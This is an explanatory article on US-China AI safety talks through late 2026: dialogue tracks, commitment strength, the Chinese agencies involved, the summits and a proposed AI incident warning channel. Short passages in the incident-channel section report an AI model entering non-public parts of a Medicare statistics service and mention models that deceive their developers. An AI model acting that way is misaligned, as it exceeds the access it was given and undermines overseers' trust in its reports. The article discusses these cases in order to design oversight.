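# AI safety dialogues with China and their effect on Chinese safety commitments

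## Kinds of talks, kinds of commitments, and who decides in China

AI safety dialogues with China are meetings at which Chinese officials, scientists or company staff discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with foreign counterparts. The dialogues multiplied in 2023, and by early December 2026 they ranged from closed seminars of professors to exchanges between the US and Chinese presidents. Most of these dangers come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and people might one day be unable to direct, correct or stop a system, which is known as loss of control. Many organisers hope the talks will lead to safety commitments, which are public undertakings by a state, a company or an institute to limit these risks, whether or not they are legally binding. It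 is much less clear that the talks bring about Chinese commitments.

The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (preventing harm from accidents and misuse) and AI security (protecting AI systems from attack), as the consultancy Concordia AI noted in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). A Chinese "safety" rule may therefore concern hacking or leaked data. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so in quotations from US officials the term means AI in general, not machines that surpass humans.

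### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" by who attends. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two Diplomacy" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. Track One is the work of professional diplomats.

Track 1 means official talks between governments. Participants act under instructions and can bind the state within the authority their government has given them. They can issue a joint statement, open a standing channel or even conclude a treaty. The clearest example on AI is the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation drawn from at least six bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Official talks do not guarantee a result. Geopolitechs,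 a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that translated Beijing's account of the meeting, summed it up as "Very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome."

In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with outside experts but take part in a private capacity. For example, a Chinese arms-control official at a closed workshop of university scientists might say that, in his personal view, Beijing might accept a duty to report dangerous test results. His remark would not commit anyone, but the foreign participants would learn what Beijing might offer. Staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which has long run such meetings, say the format lets officials go beyond their talking points, try out "trial balloon" ideas before these enter the official process, and keep in touch when formal talks collapse.

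Track 2 dialogues include no serving officials. The best known on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. A Track 2 group can publish a joint declaration, but it binds only its signatories. Adding one serving official in a private capacity would make the same meeting Track 1.5, and counts of dialogues often combine the two. Concordia AI found eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues devoted to AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, of which only two dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. The United States and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, and few were scientists or company representatives.

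An unofficial talk can affect a government only if someone passes on its ideas. USIP staff call this "transfer", and say it usually happens through confidential briefings and memos to officials, or through public speeches and articles. Their stock example is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track 2 talks and ended as Track 1. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) reprinted a passage in which George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, wrote that he was "often somewhat leery" of such talks because they might confuse others about where the United States stood. Talks with China can also confuse foreign participants about China's position. Many of the Chinese participants work at universities or institutes that the state funds or a ministry supervises, and a foreigner often cannot tell whether they are giving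 a private opinion or an official message. These ties also make transfer easier, since a professor who advises the cabinet already has access to it.

### What a promise costs to break

Commitments vary widely in strength. One reasonable way to rank them is by what a party would lose by breaking them. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who gives it | What breaking it costs |
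|---|---|---|
| Leaders' spoken understanding | Two heads of state, without an agreed text | Credit with the other leader, if he can show there was a breach |
| Political declaration | Governments, in a published text without legal force | Reputation, and a weaker hand at the next summit |
| Company pledge | The developers of the models | Standing with customers, partners and regulators |
| Working channel | Named offices on both sides | The other side's warnings and information |
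| Domestic rule | A state, to those under its jurisdiction | For a company, penalties or the loss of permission to operate; for the state, little |
| Treaty | States, under international law | A legal breach, after which the other parties may suspend their own duties |

The agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ranks lowest, even though nobody in China outranks Xi, because it lacks a written text. After the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported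 something broader and vaguer, without mentioning military decisions. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A promise is easy to break when the two sides describe its terms differently, because the side accused of breaking it can deny having made it.

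Chinese ministries probably respond more to the leader's word than to a paper signed by a vice-minister, which affects how well Beijing would carry out a promise it chose to keep. But the ranking is based on what would happen if Beijing chose not to keep it. A political declaration such as the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at the British AI summit in November 2023, at least gives critics a sentence to quote.

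Company pledges rank higher because they come from the people who train the models, and because others can punish a company that breaks them. In China, those others may well include the state. Four central government departments oversee the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with its own safety committee, so a firm's regulators would be watching if it broke a promise made through the alliance.

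A working channel commits the parties only to talk, through fixed offices and at fixed times or in fixed circumstances. It doesn't limit what either side builds. Its advantage is that a breach is immediately obvious, because a call goes unanswered, and the injured side can respond by not answering either. This advantage depends on the channel being in operation. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites people interviewed by Reuters who said the channel was not yet operational two months later.

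Domestic rules are more binding, at least for companies. China requires developers to put public generative AI services through a security review and register them with the government, and Concordia AI counted at least 117 that had done so by May 2024. The rules constrain the state itself little, because it can loosen them whenever it likes, as it did in mid-2023 when regulators softened the first draft of the generative AI measures after industry complained. Only a treaty would bind both the government and its companies, and the US-China talks on AI had not produced one by early December 2026.

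This ranking is based on the form of a commitment, not its content. China's February 2024 standard on generative AI security, for example, sets exact tests for training data, requiring a developer to check at least 4,000 samples, of which 96 per cent must comply. The standard also mentions deception, self-replication and the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons, but attaches no concrete measure to any of them. A declaration may therefore describe frontier risk better than a strong instrument, which may contain almost nothing about it.

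### Who handles AI on the Chinese side

No single Chinese body is in charge of AI safety. The Communist Party leadership is at the top and directs both the government and the armed forces. Xi leads all three, and Premier Li Qiang runs the State Council, China's cabinet. Their remarks set the limits within which ministries work. For example, at Davos in January 2024, Li spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross, which made it acceptable for lower-ranking officials to use the phrase.

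Below them, several ministries and agencies divide the work. The Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy and represents China in United Nations debates. The Commerce Ministry handles trade talks, including the dispute over US export controls, which limit Chinese access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry that builds the models, while the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and sent its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to the British summit in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the register of AI services and is concerned above all with the content the models produce for the public. The National Development and Reform Commission, an economic planning agency, also takes part in most discussions.

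These bodies have different priorities. Yin Hejun, then science minister, called AI the "largest variable in the restructuring of overall national competitiveness" in an essay that Concordia AI summarised. In the same essay, he endorsed the view that "development is the greatest security" and called for equal emphasis on development and governance. The Minister of State Security, whose ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, wrote in September 2023 of generative AI as a tool of "cognitive and public opinion warfare". Neither man was discussing loss of control, but an engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, called it a possible existential risk for humanity.

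The military talks only through its own channels, where civilian officials who discuss AI elsewhere have no say. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US and Chinese defence officials held a two-day meeting in Washington on crisis communications and a three-day meeting in Shanghai on unsafe encounters between their forces.

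State-linked institutes supply much of the ministries' technical knowledge. They include Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The industry ministry supervises the last of these, and some of its former heads have become government officials. Its researchers warned in November 2023 that loss of control of large models could have catastrophic results. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observed in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics in China are often the main conduits for policy ideas and advise high-level leaders directly. Several of the state-linked institutes joined in 2025 to form the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. None of these bodies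 can stop a company from releasing a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* found that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and that Washington has a similar muddle of competing agencies.

Because authority is so scattered, it matters which ministry leads a delegation. Officials can concede only what their own ministry controls or what others have cleared beforehand, and they tend to steer towards subjects on which they have something to gain. In Geneva the Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported. The talk was accordingly diplomatic, and the State Council's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue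 on AI* (2024) lists its subjects as the risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern". The White House's list of participants includes China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, but no Chinese military body and no Pentagon officials, so nobody listed by either government could make commitments for its military.

The dialogue under Trump took a different route, and by September 2026 it had gone to the trade negotiators. In May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In July, Beijing was still consulting internally on which ministries' officials should attend, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the first round, according to the Taiwanese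 outlet UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September as part of a round of economic talks that also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

A trade delegation can bargain over AI alongside tariffs and chips, and it has a strong reason to keep the meetings going, but it is less suited to technical work. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Ministry does not test models, so it would have to bring in people from the institutes or the regulator. The lead ministry shapes the agenda but does not fully control it, because leaders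 can always bypass their negotiators, as Trump and Xi apparently did on military decisions in Shenzhen.

### What would count as an effect

People who ask whether dialogue with China "works" often have different results in mind. The lowest level is attendance, where China sends someone, preferably someone senior. At the next level, China signs a text. The third is a domestic rule that gives Chinese developers a duty they did not have before. The last is changed conduct, as when a company runs a test it would have skipped or holds back a model it would have released. Each level needs its own evidence. Participant lists and published texts are enough to establish attendance and signature, but companies' conduct is mostly not visible to outsiders. In 2024, Concordia AI described the internal ethics and governance practices of Chinese companies as largely a black box.

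China also does not have to move through the levels in order. Its register of generative AI services opened in August 2023, about three months before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have caused that rule. Someone who knew only that China had attended the summit and regulated AI might easily assume that it had.

It is hard to attribute China's commitments to the talks, because China has its own motives and might have signed or regulated without them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing joins international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence, and to show itself as a responsible power willing to lead. Singer and colleagues reached a similar view of CnAISDA, attributing its official backing mainly to a wish to take part in global affairs. If these are the real motives, China would attend and sign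 even if no Chinese official had changed his mind. The talks and the rules may also share a cause. As models grow more capable, governments hold more talks and write more rules, so the two will rise together whether or not one produces the other.

Steps that burden a state's own developers are better evidence of commitment than steps that demand little, since a state that wants only a good image has little reason to impose such burdens. Even these steps may have domestic causes, as the Chinese rules on content clearly do. A convincing case that dialogue mattered would have to show how it influenced policy, for example through a phrase or testing method that appears first in a joint text and later in a Chinese rule, or through a person who took part in both the talks and the rule-making. Cases where China took part in the same talks but declined the text are also useful, because they show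 that participation alone was not enough and let researchers ask what differed.

The account by Singer and colleagues, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, comes closest so far to tracing the talks' effect in China. They found that a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, before any of the summits. Prominent Chinese figures later attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on extinction risk, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. On this account, the talks raised the standing of people who were already worried, an effect that is real but hard to measure. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues had not yet identified any substantive domestic policy on frontier safety that resulted from it.

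## The talks between the US and Chinese governments

The US and Chinese governments both publish accounts of their official meetings, so Track 1 talks are the easiest to check for resulting commitments. From November 2023 to November 2026, the two governments held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, agreed to set up an incident channel, and reached two understandings about military uses. Nothing they agreed to restricts what Chinese companies may build or release.

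| Meeting | Leading figures | Result on AI | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | Joe Biden, Xi Jinping | Agreement to hold government talks | No date or agenda |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center; Yang Tao | Exchange of views | Different aims, and no second round |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Donald Trump, Xi Jinping | Agreement to hold government talks | White House summary left AI out |
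| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent, He Lifeng | First AI dialogue under Trump | AI shared the day with trade |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Donald Trump, Xi Jinping | Standing dialogue and incident channel | No limits on models, no stated threshold for a warning |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Donald Trump, Xi Jinping | Spoken support for human control and, from Trump, "guardrails" | Guardrails undefined; new US chip rules |

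### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the American account of the summit, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. Neither president made any other commitment on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed the arrangements with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024, and the delegations met in Geneva six months after the summit.

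Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang, the Foreign Ministry diplomat, led the Chinese side. In separate accounts issued afterwards, the US government said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to US restrictions on its AI sector.

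The two complaints fit the explanation for the failure in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Chinese had some interest in a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease those controls in return for safety commitments, but Washington would not consider one.

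Singer's description of the Chinese team is probably slightly oversimplified, since technical ministries sent officials to Geneva alongside the diplomats. But a diplomat led the team, and an official from the industry ministry may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities. The Americans could not have had the conversation they came for without a counterpart who had run such tests and was allowed to describe them.

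The Geneva talks might have counted as a modest success if more rounds had followed. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese account of his talks with Wang mentioned a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office in January 2025. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions, so they should not be credited with that statement.

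### What reopened the talks

More than two years passed between Geneva and the next round. Xi made at least one offer in that time, when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and named AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The meeting was mainly about tariffs, rare earths and soybeans.

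American interest in the talks rose in the spring of 2026, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview. This model, built by the American company Anthropic, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first released it only to selected partners. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. By then, US Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

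The Chinese reaction changed within weeks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that official China was at first sceptical of Mythos, seeing it as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Beijing then began to worry that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools and keep China from using them, while China's telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

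Cyberattacks were an easier subject than loss of control because neither side had to accept a theory about future machines. Both countries have banks and power grids that criminals could attack with a stolen or copied model. According to the Greek news site Insider, Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. He added that constructive talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted they would be happening if China had the same lead.

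The release of Mythos better explains why the US changed its mind than why China was willing to talk, since Xi had made his offer in South Korea months earlier. Lee says only that the release drove the momentum "at least partly". China had also become better able to discuss technical questions. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

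Published accounts of the summit differ on AI. Insider reported that the two governments had signed an AI protocol, but the remarks it quoted from Bessent were about a protocol still to be written. On 17 May the White House published a summary of the results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), which covered 200 Boeing aircraft, yearly farm purchases of at least $17 billion and poultry imports, but not AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the AI dialogue two days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

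Trump confirmed on 21 May that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi, but the remarks quoted in *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi* (Guldogan, 2026) were about the AI race. Trump said that Xi had acknowledged how well the United States was doing and that the other countries were "way behind". The two governments' announcements were the reverse of what one would expect if Washington were pressing a reluctant Beijing to talk about safety.

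### New York and Washington, September 2026

The governments took four months to arrange the first round, and expectations for it were low. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Reuters in July that the two sides would probably try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Neither side's public account of the meeting mentions such a definition.

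In early September, each side also suspected that talk of slowing AI was a trick by the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI and argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a conspiracy to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to benefit the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

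He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic relations with the United States, met Bessent on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and Li Chenggang, a senior Chinese trade negotiator, also attended. The meeting lasted about eight hours, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Bessent told reporters afterwards that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that they had agreed to meet again.

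The Chinese account was much less detailed. The text of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, which says only that the teams discussed it. According to Global Times, the Commerce Ministry gave no further details when it announced the dialogue four days later as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump on the 24th. The White House published its fact sheet late on the 25th, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews quoted the passages on AI from both. They run parallel almost line by line:

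| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

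The close wording of the two statements suggests that officials worked from a common draft, which is an advance on Geneva, where each side published its own grievances. The difference between "established" and "establishment" may come from translation. The dates differ a little more, since the American text allows for an earlier meeting and the Chinese text gives the month. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) says the American date appears to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

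The only open disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". The dispute does no harm to the dialogue, but it shows how a polite Chinese reply can appear as an agreement in an American document, which matters for judging later claims about what Xi accepted.

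Neither passage sets a limit on any model, requires a test, or names the offices that would run the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue to exchange views and work together to guard against the misuse of AI. According to The Straits Times, Trump said during the same visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

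### Why it matters that trade officials are in charge

The new dialogue has more senior leaders than the Geneva talks had. Vice-Premier He outranks the ministers whose staff would have to carry out an agreement, so a commitment that needed several Chinese ministries to act together would have a better chance under him than under the head of a Foreign Ministry department. Bessent is a member of Trump's cabinet and travels with Trump to the summits. Bessent also has a reason to care about the subject, because the Treasury is responsible for the banks he worries about.

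Attaching the AI dialogue to the trade talks leaves less time for AI. In New York, it shared a day's discussion with tariffs, rare earths, farm purchases and the trade truce. The dialogue also depends on the trade talks' schedule. The two governments have extended the truce only to 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue would lose the meetings to which it is attached. A dialogue run by security or science officials would be less exposed to trade disputes, though the Geneva talks, which had that format, did not last.

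Bessent's department is also a party to the main dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He Lifeng therefore has to discuss AI safety with an official whose staff worked on the rules he most wants removed. This makes a deal exchanging looser chip restrictions for safety commitments easier to propose than it was in Geneva, but not necessarily easier to conclude. Singer argues that Washington should refuse such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.

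In May, the White House announced the Board of Trade, a new body for managing trade in non-sensitive goods. Its design seemed to keep AI and advanced chips "outside the room", as CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* put it. The AI dialogue has since brought AI to the same officials through the wider trade consultations.

Trade officials would also need help with the technical work. Singer proposes that the two sides start by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, for example how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would exclude some details, such as the prompts used to extract sensitive data and the specialist biological knowledge fed into models. Deciding case by case what is safe to share requires people who have done the testing, so Singer wants the US government to work closely with the companies.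 By mid-November, neither government had publicly named any such people. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted at the time that the staffing of the incident channel was also unknown.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the talks continued over an unplanned lunch.

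Xi's position was consistent with what he had said in September. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that besides keeping AI under human control, he wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on its safety risks. He told the other APEC leaders that technology development should stay open. From Beijing's point of view, the two messages are consistent, because accepting that the risks are shared also lets China argue for shared access to chips.

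Trump took several positions on AI within a fortnight. Before the trip, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want rules to leave the United States far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. In Shenzhen he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026). In the Chinese account of his talks with Xi, he favoured wider cooperation on AI, farm goods and energy, if the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed that account correctly. On 20 November, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails".

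Some headlines reported these remarks as an agreement, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The article's only evidence was an NBC interview in which Trump said that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails and that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The Chinese accounts of the meeting record a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan to develop an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but they do not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump gave no details on 20 November of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

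No agreed set of minimum guardrails has been confirmed. The record shows at most that Trump wants to negotiate some and believes Xi does too. He may be right about Xi, who has asked for cooperation on AI risks since at least 2025. But The Diplomat observed that year that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. Guardrails without a written text could collapse for the same reason, as could the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

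Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). This reading makes Trump's remarks more coherent, and Bessent has said much the same. He said in May that the talks depended on America's lead and, as TechRadar reported, argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories must preserve it. His comments leave open what Washington would do if Chinese models caught up, which is when, on Singer's argument, the two countries would most need the talks.

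### The next round and the Miami summit

Under the September texts, the dialogue was to meet again in or before November. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that both sides had formally confirmed a meeting for 27 November, again within the trade consultation mechanism, and that teams had been working out the agenda and list of participants online and in person. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place, and no result is known. TechRadar's 28 November article on Bessent's remarks about military AI does not mention a meeting the day before, but this is weak evidence either way because the article was about the presidents' understanding in Shenzhen.

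Washington might also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and he attended it. China's wording is also consistent with this, since the meeting took place in November. But a conversation between presidents about whether guardrails are desirable is not the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had said he expected. If the meeting counted, the dialogue's technical work would be no further along than it was in September.

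Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami, planned for mid-December. As of early December, no agreement on AI had been confirmed for that meeting.

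## The warning channel for AI incidents

By early December 2026, the incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on in September was still mostly a promise. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House each gave it one sentence. A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November, EconoTimes reported, he described the aim as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models.

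For a warning to reach the other government, a developer would first have to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. Officials would then decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. If it is, a designated office would send the message, and an office on the other side would check it and act. The two governments have agreed only that a line will connect them. They have not said publicly how a warning would reach that line or what the receiver should do with it.

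The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Each side staffs its centre around the clock and sends short messages in a fixed format, mostly routine notices required by arms control agreements. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees merit in such a format because drafting it would force Washington and Beijing to think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. She also notes that a government knows when it moves a missile, but may be among the last to hear of a frontier AI failure because private companies build and run the systems.

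### What companies must tell their governments

Neither government's text on the channel requires developers to monitor their models for incidents or to report what they find. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country already has some reporting rules, but they cover different people.

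| Rule | Who must report | What, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incidents, to the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, once the agency's detailed rule applies |
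| China's cyber incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | Incidents above a set severity, to regulators and in some cases the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |
| China's vulnerability rules, in force since September 2021 | Makers of network products | Security flaws, to the industry ministry | 2 days |

China's deadlines are much shorter, so a Chinese regulator would probably learn of a serious break-in at a Chinese company the same day the company did. But the duty to report falls on whoever runs the damaged network. On a plain reading, a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American bank would have nothing to report under these measures, because no Chinese network was harmed. China's rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, but that is a different problem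 from an agent breaking into a network.

California puts the duty to report on the developer, who is most likely to know the cause. Its definition of a critical incident is narrow and mostly concerns death or injury, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers report to the state, so someone would still have to tell the federal government. Al-Sayed describes federal oversight of AI models as largely voluntary and notes that some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported themselves. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of models are also voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to step in if a laboratory proceeds despite safety concerns.

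So each country has a gap in the information the channel needs most. Washington could promise in good faith to warn Beijing promptly and then have no information to send.

### Where to set the threshold

In September Bessent spoke of warnings about AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He later told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological attacks. These are topics for discussion, and an official could not use them to decide whether a particular incident warranted alerting Beijing.

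Triolo's suggestion is more usable. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on more serious incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital offline.

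In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Had the service been Chinese, only Triolo's trigger would have required a warning. Triolo's trigger allows an early warning because the sender needs to know only that an agent got in, but it might also produce so many minor notices that the receiver stops reading them closely. Chan's would produce few messages, each deserving attention, but the hospital would already be offline when one arrived. A sensible compromise would be to use Triolo's trigger for government systems and critical infrastructure, and Chan's for everything else.

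Some dangerous errors would not set off either trigger. Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, relays a CNN report that US forces nearly seized a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-generated intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft with armed personnel had already taken off when someone caught the mistake. No agent had broken into anything and nobody was hurt, but the mistake could have started a military crisis.

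Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes covering a wider range of events in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026): major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. Unexpected behaviour is the most ambitious item because it would include things a company sees in its own laboratory before anyone outside is affected, and it is also the item companies would resist most.

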